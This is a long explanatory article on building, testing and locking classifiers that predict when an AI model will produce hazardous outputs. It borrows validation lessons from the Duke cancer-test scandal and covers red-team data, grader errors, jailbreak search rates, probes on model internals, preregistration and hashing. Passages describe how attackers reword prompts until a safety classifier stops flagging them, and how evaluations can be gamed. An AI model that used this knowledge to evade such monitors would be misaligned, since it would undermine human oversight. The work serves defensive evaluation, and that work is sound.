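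The order has two locks because the laboratory may need to adjust its methods during the second step, while the computations stay fixed from the end of discovery. If the researchers change anything after the bright line, they have to return to validation, and a substantial change during a trial may mean starting the trial again. The committee allows one exception, which applies when no independent samples exist. Researchers may then move on to validation without confirming the classifier first, but it is more likely to fail there.

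The last step is necessary because an accurate prediction may not improve anyone's treatment. If the alternative drug works no better for the patients whom a test classifies as resistant, the result gives their doctors no reason to switch. Similarly, a context classifier could predict hazardous outputs well, but refusing the flagged requests might do little good if users reworded them.

### Four of the criteria for a trial

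McShane, Cavenagh and colleagues (2013) turned these lessons into a 30-item checklist in *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials*. Lisa McShane was the NCI statistician who had re-examined the Duke tests. The NCI planned to use the checklist to review trial proposals, so it is a funder's standard rather than a law. Four of the items most directly concern locking.

Laboratories change their chemicals, instruments and scoring methods over time, often for good reasons. Criterion 5 therefore requires planners to establish, before a trial, when the test was definitively locked and whether the current version gives results comparable to those of earlier versions.

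Criterion 14, which covers the computations, requires the trial's planners to establish that the whole algorithm is "completely locked down" and identical to the version claimed to perform well. The algorithm includes the cut-offs, the method of stating confidence in a prediction, and all processing of the raw data before classification. A team could document every line of a new version's code and still fail this criterion, because the evidence of good performance comes from the old version. If the team changes anything, it may need a new validation, unless it can show in some other way that the change did no harm.

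Pre-processing is easy to overlook because it can change a result without any change to the code. A common step subtracts the batch average from each measurement. A tumour's gene activity of 8 becomes +2 in a batch that averages 6 and −1 in a batch that averages 9. With a cut-off of 0, the tumour is positive in the first batch and negative in the second. A separate criterion therefore requires the test to work on one patient at a time, for example by comparing each patient with a fixed reference set. A context classifier that flagged the riskiest 5% of each day's prompts would have the same fault, because whether it flagged a prompt would depend on what other people asked that day.

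Under criterion 18, reviewers ask whether earlier validations were rigorous and "unequivocally blinded". A signed and dated record should show that the classifier was locked before anyone released the validation data. A third party, whom McShane and colleagues call an "honest broker", can hold the patients' outcomes. The researchers should report every validation attempt, including the failures. At Duke, a broker with its own copy of the outcomes could have noticed that the data for 24 patients had been altered.

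Criterion 23 requires the written plan for the trial that follows to state the hypotheses, methods, analysis, reasons for the sample size, and every detail of the locked test. The aim is to treat the test as strictly as a new drug, whose formula nobody would change partway through a trial.

A test that meets such standards can still warrant more trust at some scores than at others. Oncotype DX, one of the six commercial tests that the Institute of Medicine examined, uses 21 genes to estimate the risk that a breast cancer will return. McShane and colleagues describe how TAILORx, a trial that tested more than 10,000 tumours, used that score. Patients with low scores received hormone treatment without chemotherapy, because good evidence from an earlier trial's stored samples showed that chemotherapy would help them little. Patients with high scores received both. The evidence was inconclusive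 for patients with scores in between, so the trial assigned them chemotherapy at random.

### Building and testing a classifier in one trial

Following the full order takes years and several groups of patients. In 2005, Boris Freidlin and Richard Simon, two NCI statisticians, proposed a shortcut called the adaptive signature design, which builds a classifier and tests it within a single trial. (Simon later helped write the NCI's criteria.) The design suits a drug that may help only some patients when nobody yet knows how to identify them.

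The trial assigns patients at random to the new drug or the standard treatment. At the end, the researchers first compare the two treatments across all patients, using a strict significance level such as 4%. If the new drug does better, they stop there. If it doesn't, they use the patients who enrolled in the first half of the trial to build a classifier of who benefits, following a procedure they specified in advance. They apply this classifier to the patients from the second half, who serve as a held-out test set, and compare the two treatments among those it flags, using a significance level of 1%. A useless drug has at most a 4% chance of passing the first test and a 1% chance of passing the second, so the chance of a false success is no more than 5%.

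A rough calculation shows how the design can help detect a benefit limited to some patients. Suppose a trial has 400 patients, half on each treatment, and 25% respond to the standard treatment. The new drug raises the response rate to 75% in one-fifth of patients and makes no difference to the rest. An ordinary trial at the 5% level would detect the drug's benefit about 59% of the time. Testing at the 4% level, to reserve 1% for the second test, lowers this to 55%. But a perfect classifier would flag about 40 patients in the second half, and comparing the treatments among them would detect the benefit about 75% of the time.

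The weakness is that the researchers can build the classifier from only 200 patients. If it flagged 40 patients but the drug could help only half of them, the second test would succeed 16% of the time. A separate later trial that tested an equally mediocre classifier on 400 new patients, at the full 5% significance level, would succeed about 64% of the time. Its classifier would probably also be better, because the researchers could build it from all 400 patients in the first trial.

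A later trial can also use different hospitals and a different laboratory. The two halves of a single trial usually share both, and McShane and colleagues warn that a technical fault affecting a whole dataset will be in every part of it. The adaptive signature design therefore can't show whether the classifier works at other hospitals or with another laboratory.

### Where the analogy with AI holds, and where it breaks

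Cancer medicine and AI evaluation face much the same statistical problem. For its doxorubicin classifier, the Duke group had more than 12,000 gene measurements on just 22 cell lines. With so many measurements and so few cases, some genes will separate the two classes by luck. A prompt also has an enormous number of features that a classifier could use, and hazardous outputs are often rare. McShane and colleagues point out that whether researchers can build a reliable diagnostic classifier depends most on the number of cases in the rarer class. A million harmless conversations therefore can't make up for a sample of only 30 hazardous ones.

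The incentives are similar too. Some people involved in the Duke trials had patents on the tests or financial ties to companies set up to market them, and hadn't disclosed these interests. The university also had its reputation to protect. An AI company has a stronger case for releasing a model if it can show that the model misbehaves only in contexts the company can flag, and the company usually builds the classifier itself.

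Mistakes are easier to catch in AI because people can read prompts. Baggerly and Coombes note that doctors have intuitions about a single marker but have to take a 50-gene signature on faith, which helps to explain how reversed labels went unnoticed for years. If an AI classifier's labels were reversed, so that it flagged cake recipes and passed requests for nerve agents, someone would notice within minutes, though they might miss subtler errors.

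AI developers can also repeat their measurements. A patient who has received one drug can't go back and receive the other under the same conditions, and a tumour sample eventually runs out. A developer can give the same prompt to the same model a hundred times, or change only the system prompt and compare the results. New test cases also cost much less than new patients, so a developer has less reason to accept the compromises of the adaptive signature design. Developers can usually afford a separate confirmatory evaluation, although people may still have to check the grading. The low cost also makes it easy to run unreported tests, so registration matters more in AI than one would expect from the medical precedent.

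The medical timetable also suits AI poorly. The advanced lung cancer trial at Duke lasted more than three years, and human biology didn't change in that time. A company may replace an AI model within months, and models differ in which prompts lead them to produce hazardous outputs. A developer who followed the medical sequence at its usual pace could confirm a classifier for a model that nobody uses any more.

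Medicine offers the least guidance on people who adapt to the classifier. Tumours can become resistant to a drug, but they don't deliberately change to evade a test. Someone who wants a hazardous output can try different wordings until the classifier stops flagging them. Sensitivity measured on prompts from people who didn't know about the classifier may therefore be higher than its sensitivity against attackers who do.

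Publishing a context classifier in full would let attackers practise against it in private, which complicates the openness that the Duke case seems to call for. Baggerly and Coombes could find the Duke errors because some of the data and code were public. McShane and colleagues consider public access desirable but require only that a trial's sponsors and oversight bodies be able to examine the data, code and scripts. An AI developer could meet that requirement by giving outside evaluators the complete locked classifier and publishing only enough to prove later that it hadn't changed.

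## Building the classifier on red-team data

During discovery, the first stage of the Institute of Medicine's process, an AI developer can still change the definition of harm, the grader and the classifier. The grader has to come before the classifier because the classifier learns any mistakes in the grader's labels.

### Defining the hazard and checking the grader

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest borrowed one from earlier work or left it to the grading model.

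A definition of harmful output must specify whether obeying a harmful request is enough, or whether the output must also be able to hurt someone. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, one model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Another response began by agreeing to explain bomb-making but then gave a recipe for a sauce. The team's definition depends on how serious the request is. For weapons or hacking, steps towards the goal count as harmful even if they wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the content must plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes don't count. The first author labelled 520 trial responses before writing this definition, then locked it and labelled the 1,040 responses used in the study. A trial round like this is worth copying because it can reveal cases, such as the sauce recipe, that few people would think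 of in advance.

Wan and colleagues then gave the same 1,040 responses to eight automatic graders. Humans had labeled 48 of the responses harmful and 992 harmless. The table shows five of the graders, with percentages calculated from the published counts, plus an imaginary grader that calls everything harmless.

| Grader | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs marked harmful | Overall agreement with the human labels |
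|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything harmless | 48 (100%) | 0 | 95.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 (73%) | 45 (4.5%) | 92.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 (44%) | 6 (0.6%) | 97.4% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 (15%) | 27 (2.7%) | 96.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 (6%) | 20 (2.0%) | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | 9 (19%) | 8 (0.8%) | 98.4% |

The HarmBench classifier matches the human labels 97.4% of the time but misses almost half of the harmful outputs. Developers should therefore report false-positive and false-negative rates separately. One person assigned the labels, so some apparent errors may be outputs that reasonable people would label differently.

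The graders' mistakes also followed patterns that a context classifier could learn. OpenAI Moderation marked 34 harmless responses from Llama-3 as harmful, and 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests for bombs or other weapons. A context classifier trained on those labels would learn to flag bomb requests that the model reliably refuses. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful responses, and 14 of those 16 were misinformation. A context classifier trained on its labels would learn to treat requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews, as safe.

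A grader's errors can be acceptable in one study and make its labels unreliable in another. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept spoken input, compared a model grader's labels with human labels on 500 responses. The grader missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses but marked 43 of 314 safe ones (14%) as unsafe. The researchers note that their attack success rates are therefore upper bounds, which is acceptable when the aim is to avoid understating a risk. But if only 3.6% of outputs were hazardous, as in the table in the first section, nearly four in five of that grader's "unsafe" labels would be wrong.

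Measuring how often a grader misses harm requires many harmful outputs. GPT-4o missed 9 of 48, or 19%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 32%. Labelling more responses at random would narrow that range slowly, since it took 1,040 responses to find those 48. The developer should instead seek out responses that are likely to be harmful and have people label them without seeing the grader's verdict. The confirmatory evaluation will need the grader's rates of both missed harms and false alarms to correct its estimates.

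### Agreement among graders

Human labels are expensive, so developers often ask several models for a verdict and treat disagreement as a sign of unclear instructions. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether clearer instructions improve the verdicts. They had five models from three companies score news summaries, medical conversations and chat dialogues. They split each rubric (the written scoring instructions) into clauses, found the clauses that caused the most disagreement, and had one of the five models, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite those clauses without access to human labels.

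On the news summaries, agreement among the models rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that Han and Kim had set beforehand. For comparison, they also rewrote an equal number of less contested clauses. On all three datasets, the scores from those rewrites were slightly closer to the human ratings than the scores from the targeted rewrites, though the differences could be due to chance.

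Han and Kim's explanation is that an unclear clause has several possible readings, and a model that rewrites it cannot determine which one the human raters meant. The models then agree on a reading that may be wrong. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between models to find unclear clauses, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. They studied quality rather than harm, but the same thing could easily happen with a hazard definition. If graders are split on whether a dangerous answer still counts as hazardous when it includes warnings, the evaluators have to decide.

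A grader may give the same output different labels. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta had nine models grade items chosen for being hard to judge. The models changed 2–9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the question, added a random string to the instructions or swapped the order of two arguments. When the researchers kept objecting to a verdict, the models changed it 25–71% of the time, and the changes made the verdicts less accurate on balance. A developer who asks the grader to reconsider only the labels that look wrong will therefore probably make those labels less accurate, and will also push them towards the developer's own expectations. The grader should judge every output the same number of times, in a fresh conversation each time.

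### Collecting the data

The share of successful attacks in a red-team file depends heavily on who searched for them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined techniques from one pool into jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They built 1,000 by random search and 500 with guidance from experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks (6%) and 385 of the expert ones (77%) were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (2%) and 231 (46%). Both searches used the same models, so the gap comes from the searchers. The experts concentrated on a few effective techniques, so a file of their attempts would over-represent those techniques.

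Each red-team record should state who found the case, which technique and template they used, which version of the model they tested, and whether they adjusted the prompt after seeing an earlier answer. It should also include the deployment context. The practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed tended to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user was. A context classifier has to learn from those details, so testers need to vary them on purpose.

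The file also needs cases in which nothing went wrong. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks, tested normal use with 1,120 short questions from Quora. Such questions can show whether a defence interferes with everyday requests, but in a training file they would let a classifier succeed by telling short questions from long, strange prompts. If every prompt framed as fiction is an attack, the classifier will learn to flag fiction. The developer should therefore add failed attacks, harmless look-alikes such as real scenes from novels or a nurse's questions about overdoses, and a sample of ordinary traffic.

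Because a model's answers vary, the developer should run each context several times and record how many runs were hazardous. A context that produces a hazardous output 5% of the time has a 40% chance of producing at least one in ten runs, so a rule that labels a context hazardous if any of ten runs is hazardous would label it almost at random. The count is more informative than this label. The developer can train the classifier on counts and apply the rule only where the evaluation requires a yes or no.

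The rule also multiplies the grader's false alarms. The search for refusal phrases wrongly marked 2.7% of harmless outputs as hazardous. If those errors occur at random, 24% of completely harmless contexts would be labeled hazardous because of at least one false alarm in ten runs. Requiring two hazardous runs would cut this to about 3%, but it would catch the 5% context only 9% of the time. A developer who wants to find rare hazards therefore needs a grader with very few false alarms, or people to check each hazardous verdict.

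### Choosing the features and the type of classifier

A context classifier may use only what exists before the model responds, namely the prompt and its deployment context. Red-team files contain other information that would raise its score unfairly. If testers stop as soon as they get a harmful answer, the last prompt in a session is usually one that produced harmful output. A classifier given a prompt's place in the session would therefore be partly using the outcome to make its prediction. The developer needs the session records and the testers' names to divide the data, but should exclude them from the classifier's inputs.

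A developer with access to the model's internals can also use its internal state. For *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), researchers recorded that state just before the model produced its first token and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a harmful response:

probability of harm = σ(W·h + b)

Here *h* is the list of numbers that describes the internal state, *W* holds the weights learned in training, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues' predictor reads the state one token later, and Mishra and colleagues' monitor reads the response as the model writes it. The opening words help because they often show whether the model is complying. But a system that reads them can only interrupt a response, so its score isn't comparable with the score of a classifier that reads only the context.

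The classifier itself can take three main forms.

| | Transparency | Data needed | Ease of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Anyone can read it and dispute it | Little, but its author must think of each pattern | Save a page of text |
| Trained text classifier or probe | Low, since the rule consists of learned weights | Many labelled contexts of both kinds | Save the weights, the code and, for a probe, the model it reads |
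| Prompted language model | The instructions are readable but the route to a verdict is not | Little, but enough to test the wording | Easy if the developer holds the model, hard if another company hosts it and may change it |

The wording of the prompt strongly affects how well a prompted model classifies. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, asked the small model Llama-3.1-8B to spot malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails. Across four wordings, it caught between 11% and 93% of them. The wording that caught 93% also raised false alarms on 19% of harmless prompts. The best wording with a tolerable false-alarm rate caught 46%, while a trained probe caught 68% at about the same false-alarm rate. The probe also gives a score, so its developer can move the cut-off, whereas each wording gave one fixed trade-off between detections and false alarms. A larger model would presumably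 do better. Fomin's classifiers predict whether a prompt is malicious, not whether the model will respond harmfully, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a context classifier would do.

A written rule is a sensible starting point. If a trained classifier can't clearly outperform it on unfamiliar cases, the developer should lock the rule, because outsiders can check it more easily.

### Holding out whole groups

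Developers commonly use cross-validation to estimate how well a classifier will do on new cases. They divide the exploratory data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part. Dividing red-team data at random gives scores that are much too high.

Suppose a file contains 40 tricks, each in ten slightly different wordings, and 20 of the tricks work on the model. A worthless classifier copies the label of the most similar prompt in its training data. If the developer splits the prompts randomly into training and test sets, nearly every test prompt has several rewordings in the training data, so the classifier scores close to 100%. If the developer keeps all ten wordings of a trick in the same set, the classifier has to copy from an unrelated trick and is right about half the time. The second score is accurate, because the classifier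 has learned nothing that helps it label new tricks.

Some real datasets contain many versions of the same request. The *AlcaTRAz* test set has 25,760 prompts, which the researchers made by putting 1,120 basic requests through 22 attacks and keeping the originals. If a developer trained on a random 80% of these prompts, each remaining prompt would have about 18 other versions of the same request in the training data. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, describes a released set of attacks that all share one underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. The researchers replaced it with a version that had 850 different requests.

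Prompts from the same dataset can act as near-duplicates too. Fomin combined 18 datasets, about 105,000 prompts, and trained a probe to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one entire dataset at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across the four models tested, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly by recognising its source. The probe scored 0.997 on the datasets' official test sets, which didn't expose the problem because they came from the same sources as the training data.

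Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so a developer can't rely on a better training method to close the gap. More varied data seems more likely to help.

Each held-out group must be wide enough to include closely related examples. Fomin held out two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. Accuracy on them averaged 71% when they were held out one at a time, but 45% when they were held out together, because training on one had helped with the other. The natural ways to group red-team data are by attack family, tester, template and underlying request. The developer should try each grouping in turn and check accuracy on the worst group as well as the average.

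Scores don't always fall when an attack family is held out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a detector that still caught 99.98% of attacks, with no false alarms, when four attack families were held out in turn. All four families try to extract the system prompt, so they may have a lot in common. The researchers also split the harmless prompts at random between training and test, so the two sets were probably similar. Holding out whole sources of harmless prompts as well would be a harder test of false alarms.

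### Choosing the cut-off

The right cut-off depends on how bad a missed hazard is compared with a false alarm. Let *p* be the chance that a context produces a hazardous output, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag every context where the chance of a hazardous output is above 1 in 51, or about 2%.

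A classifier trained on red-team data will overstate the chance that a context in real use is hazardous. Suppose 30% of the contexts in the red-team data are hazardous, but only 0.5% of those in real use are. If the classifier gives a context a 60% chance of being hazardous, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Adjusting for the lower rate in real use multiplies those odds by (0.005/0.995) / (0.3/0.7), or about 0.012, which reduces the chance to 1.7%. The classifier should therefore leave this context unflagged. The adjustment is only a rough starting point because it assumes that hazardous contexts in real use look like the ones the red team found, which is doubtful.

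Comparing the errors at two possible cut-offs is often easier. At a cut-off of 0.5, Fomin's probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. At 0.9, it caught 59.5% and wrongly flagged 3.7%. Suppose a context classifier had the same error rates, and that 50 of every 10,000 requests would produce a hazardous output. The 0.5 cut-off would catch about six more of those 50 and raise 308 more false alarms, or about 53 for each extra catch. It is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm.

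The people responsible for the product should set that ratio, and they may want a different one for nerve agents than for insults. The developer should then choose the cut-off using scores from the held-out groups, because scores on the training data make the classifier look better than it is. Fomin found that the best cut-off varied widely from one held-out dataset to another, so a cut-off that works well on average may work poorly on a new source.

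### When the grader and the classifier share errors

If the grader and the context classifier make the same mistakes, the test can't reveal them. Suppose 100 contexts are hazardous, and the grader misses 20 because it doesn't recognise fake reviews as harmful. If the classifier misses the same 20 and flags the other 80, its measured sensitivity is 100%, but its true sensitivity is 80%. If it missed a different 20, its measured sensitivity would be 75%, and the developer would know that it was missing hazardous contexts.

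Building both instruments on the same language model makes such overlap likely, and using models from different companies may not prevent it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On general questions, each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On pairs from a safety dataset, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. At that correlation, the three provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges, by the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ the correlation. Keeping only the responses on which three models agree, as Wang and colleagues do, is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

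Smaller open models made fairly different mistakes from the leading ones, with a correlation of only 0.07 on the general questions, but they made many more. A different type of system may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic judge and found that the two tended to make mistakes in the same places.

The grader can also miss errors that it shares with the model under test. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), model judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

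The most direct check is for the developer to measure the classifier's sensitivity twice on the same sample, once against the grader's labels and once against human labels. If sensitivity is clearly higher against the grader's labels, the classifier and grader probably share errors, and the developer should rebuild one of them on a different basis.

### Deciding when to lock

A classifier is ready to lock when new exploratory data stop changing it. By that point, people can label fresh outputs from the written definition without inventing new rules. The developer knows both of the grader's error rates, with enough hazardous examples to trust the miss rate. Adding another tester's cases barely changes the scores on held-out groups, and a colleague with only the files and written instructions gets the same flags.

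The classifier isn't ready to lock if its score drops sharply on one held-out group and nobody knows why, or if leaving out one tester's cases changes which contexts it flags. It is also a bad sign if a small change in the cut-off turns a pass into a failure, or if the developer still hopes to use the confirmatory evaluation to choose between two versions.

The last step before locking should be a rehearsal of the whole procedure on cases that won't count. Before their evaluation, Han and Kim ran 30 invented items through every grader and tried out the other steps. They found that one company's service ignored the required output format and that a length limit had cut off 9 of 90 trial outputs. Their rule for choosing clauses would also have left too few for a fair comparison in 10 of 11 cases. They fixed all three problems before collecting any results. A developer who finds such problems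 should fix them and rehearse again before locking.

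## Freezing the classifier so that others can check it

After a clean rehearsal, the developer freezes everything that could still change a flag, a label or the verdict on the classifier. Outsiders will later want to check that the classifier they are given is the one the developer tested, and that the developer finished it before seeing any results.

### What to freeze

| Item | What to record | What can happen if it stays open |
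|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The weights, or the full text of the rule or prompt | The developer tests several versions and reports the best |
| Input processing | How the software combines the system prompt, earlier turns and tools, and where it cuts long inputs | A new length limit hides part of the context, so the flags change although the weights don't |
| Cut-off | One number | The developer lowers it until sensitivity passes |
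| Tested model | Exact version, system prompts, tools, randomness of answers, runs per context | Someone switches to a setting in which the missed contexts are harmless |
| Grader | Definition of harm, instructions, model version, threshold | New wording relabels missed hazards as harmless |
| Decoding settings (how a model picks its words) | Randomness, length limit and items per request, for the classifier and grader too if they are language models | The grader runs out of tokens before it reaches a verdict |
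| Parsing and retries | How the software reads a verdict, and what it does with one it can't read | The team repeats only the unwelcome verdicts |
| Exclusions | Which cases drop out, and who decides | Missed hazards become "ambiguous" |
| Hypothesis | The measures, the contexts and the expected result | The report claims success on whichever contexts went well |
| Analysis code | The scripts for every calculation | The team picks the calculation that gives a pass |
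| Pass mark | The lowest result that counts as success | Any result can count as success |

Length limits and parsing rules can produce a false finding. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes an automated search for better settings around a small language model. The search found a setting that seemed to fix the model's poor performance, and the gain held up on new items. But the original setting gave the model so few tokens to think with that, in a corrected re-evaluation, the software couldn't read an answer to any of the 556 items. The gain came from items that now had a readable answer. The same could happen with a grader. If the software counts an unreadable verdict as "not hazardous", raising the grader's length limit will increase the number of outputs counted as hazardous, even though the tested model's behavior hasn't changed.

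An audit of the same search found that the software had been sending the model the correct answers as part of the conversation. Repeating the experiment didn't expose this because every repeat contained the same mistake. The developer should therefore save the complete text of each request and read some of the requests before locking.

Recording a setting doesn't guarantee that it took effect. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) report losing a batch of 100 requests because their instruction to turn off the model's reasoning never reached it, and every reply hit the length limit. When they checked how several providers handled such settings, they found four cases where a service didn't behave as documented. In one, the reply was 39 times as long as the limit. Another provider refused requests with a temperature of 0, the usual setting for making answers as repeatable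 as possible.

### Hashes, tags and dates

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. Anyone who has the file and the published hash can therefore check within seconds whether the file has changed.

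A version-control tag is a label attached to one exact state of a project's files. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* uses both a tag and a SHA-256 hash for its plan. The hash is in the plan's header, and the tag is at the matching point in the project's history. Whenever someone saves a change to the project, software recalculates the hash and rejects the change if the result differs from the hash in the header. If the plan has a flaw, the rules require a new version with its own tag and hash, and the original stays in place.

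This prevents accidental and quiet edits, but it is weak evidence for an outsider, because the project's owner can replace the file and the hash together and rewrite the history and its dates. The hash becomes convincing once someone else holds a dated copy, so the developer should also put it in a public registry.

Hashes also allow evaluators to keep hazardous prompts secret and still prove later which ones they used:

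1. The evaluators save the prompts in a file, add a long random string and calculate the hash.
2. They publish the hash and keep the file private.
3. After the test, they give the file to an auditor, who recalculates the hash and compares it with the published one.

Without the random string, anyone could work out a two-decimal cut-off between 0.00 and 1.00 by hashing all 101 possible values and seeing which one matched. If the evaluators hash each prompt separately, with its own random string, an auditor can pick 50 to inspect without seeing the rest. Zhu and Zhang use hashes in a similar way. They don't publish the raw replies from AI providers, but their public files include a hash for each withheld file.

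A dated hash proves that a file existed by that date, but not that nobody had already seen the test results. A developer could run the test, adjust the cut-off, and then register the hash. A developer could also register 20 hashes and later reveal only the file that did best. The hash also doesn't prove that the registered classifier produced the reported flags, which an auditor can check only by running the classifier again.

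Request logs can help show that a plan was frozen before testing began. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of language models that grade essays, all 110,571 recorded requests are dated after the plan was frozen, though the logs are the study's own. In the last of their four registered studies, Xu and Chen committed one set of hashes after the first call instead of before it, so they presented all of that study's results as descriptive rather than as tests of its hypotheses.

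The best evidence that nobody had seen the results before registration is that the results could not have existed yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* meets this standard by using a model that has not been released at the time of registration. A context classifier can meet it if the test uses only contexts that people write after the registration date.

### Who keeps the record

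In self-registration, the developer keeps the plan and hashes in its own files. This takes almost no effort and can cover every detail, but outsiders have to trust the developer about the dates. It suits a classifier that only directs further testing, where the developer mostly needs to guard against changing its own mind later.

An outside registry independently records when a plan was registered. AsPredicted takes short plans on a standard form, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) accepts longer ones. A developer could cheat by registering many plans privately and publishing only the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* reports that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and that the OSF makes plans public after a set period. These measures make cheating harder but don't rule it out, because a developer could reword the plan or register different plans with different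 registries. A registry also relies on the developer's word that nobody has seen the results.

An outside evaluator who holds the test data can prevent the developer from seeing it early, as the honest broker does in the cancer criteria. The developer hands over the locked classifier before the evaluator runs the tested model on any of the test contexts. The evaluator then grades the outputs and calculates the result.

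This arrangement is weaker when the tested model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer could read the test prompts and use them to improve the next classifier. The evaluator should therefore use each set of prompts only once. If the developer pays for the test and can decide whether to publish it, a bad result may also go unpublished, so the plan still belongs in a public registry. An outside evaluator is most worth the expense when the developer wants to claim that unflagged contexts are safe.

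### A filled-in registration

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* provides an eight-field template for AsPredicted. The version below adapts it to an imaginary classifier that predicts when an assistant, Model M, will explain how to break into accounts or networks. The numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Data collected yet? | No. Testers will write the contexts from 2 to 13 November 2026, and nobody has run Model M on any of them. |
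| 2. Hypothesis | On the 1 October version of Model M, classifier 1.0 flags more than 70% of hazardous contexts and leaves more than 90% of the others unflagged. |
| 3. Measures | A context is hazardous if at least 2 of its 10 outputs are hazardous. Sensitivity = flagged hazardous contexts ÷ all hazardous contexts. Specificity = unflagged harmless contexts ÷ all harmless contexts. |
| 4. Conditions | Model M: four system prompts, with and without web search, temperature 1, limit of 2,000 tokens. Classifier: cut-off 0.35. Grader: a model on the team's own machines, temperature 0, one output per request. Hashes of all weights, prompts and settings follow. |
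| 5. Analyses | A 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) for each measure. The classifier passes if the lower ends are above 70% and 90%. The hash of the analysis script follows. |
| 6. Exclusions | A valid verdict is exactly "hazardous" or "not hazardous". The grader repeats an invalid verdict once with the same settings. If that fails, two people who can't see the flag label the output, and a third settles any disagreement. The run ends without a result if more than 2% of verdicts need people. |
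| 7. Sample size | 3,000 contexts with 10 outputs each. The team expects about 300 hazardous contexts. |
| 8. Other | The grader labels 200 reference outputs before, halfway through and after the run. The run ends without a result if either later pass differs from the first on more than 12, or if Model M's version changes. Results for single kinds of context are exploratory. |

Model M already exists, so the "no" in the first field depends on the contexts being new. The original template also requires a rule for which future models are eligible, detailed enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. An exact version replaces that rule here, but the same standard is useful for every field, and an outsider should be able to apply each entry without asking the developer what it means.

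The exclusion rule is much stricter than the original study's. The researchers in that study retried each invalid answer once before dropping it, and they discarded a model's results if more than half its answers were invalid. Gemini 3 Pro Preview has no usable results on either task. Dropping unreadable verdicts is riskier when hazards are rare. If 5% of outputs are hazardous, a test that drops 5% of its outputs could in theory lose every hazardous one, and a grader may well refuse to judge the most dangerous outputs.

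### Registered models and a single final test

A plan can describe an unfinished classifier. In 2025, Gallitto and colleagues proposed "registered models" for biomedical machine learning, in which researchers deposit the finished model instead. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (Shoeibi and Yousefi, 2026) summarises the proposal as making the model's weights and preprocessing steps public before testing the model on outside data. Anyone can then run the same model on the same cases. A developer who can't safely publish a classifier of hazardous outputs could deposit its hashes instead.

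Shoeibi and Yousefi's own study follows much the same order. They tested whether the representations of cells in three models trained on single-cell gene activity help predict how strongly a cell reacts when researchers suppress one of its genes. Before the test, they locked how they split the data, the starting points for training and the rule for naming the outcome. They kept all cases involving the same gene in the same part of the data. They rehearsed on the training and validation data, then ran the final test once for each model on each of two datasets. At the start of the test on the larger dataset, they rechecked the hashes of the labels and the data split. The validation scores also matched the rehearsal almost exactly, which is good evidence that the software hadn't changed in between.

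Under the locked rule, a model counted as a strong success only if it beat a simple predictor by at least 0.02, both on average and in at least four of five training runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. On the larger dataset, the best model, Geneformer, beat the simple predictor by 0.029 on average, but fewer than four of the runs reached 0.02. Shoeibi and Yousefi therefore had to call the result a partial replication, but without the written requirement for individual runs, they could have reported the average as a success.

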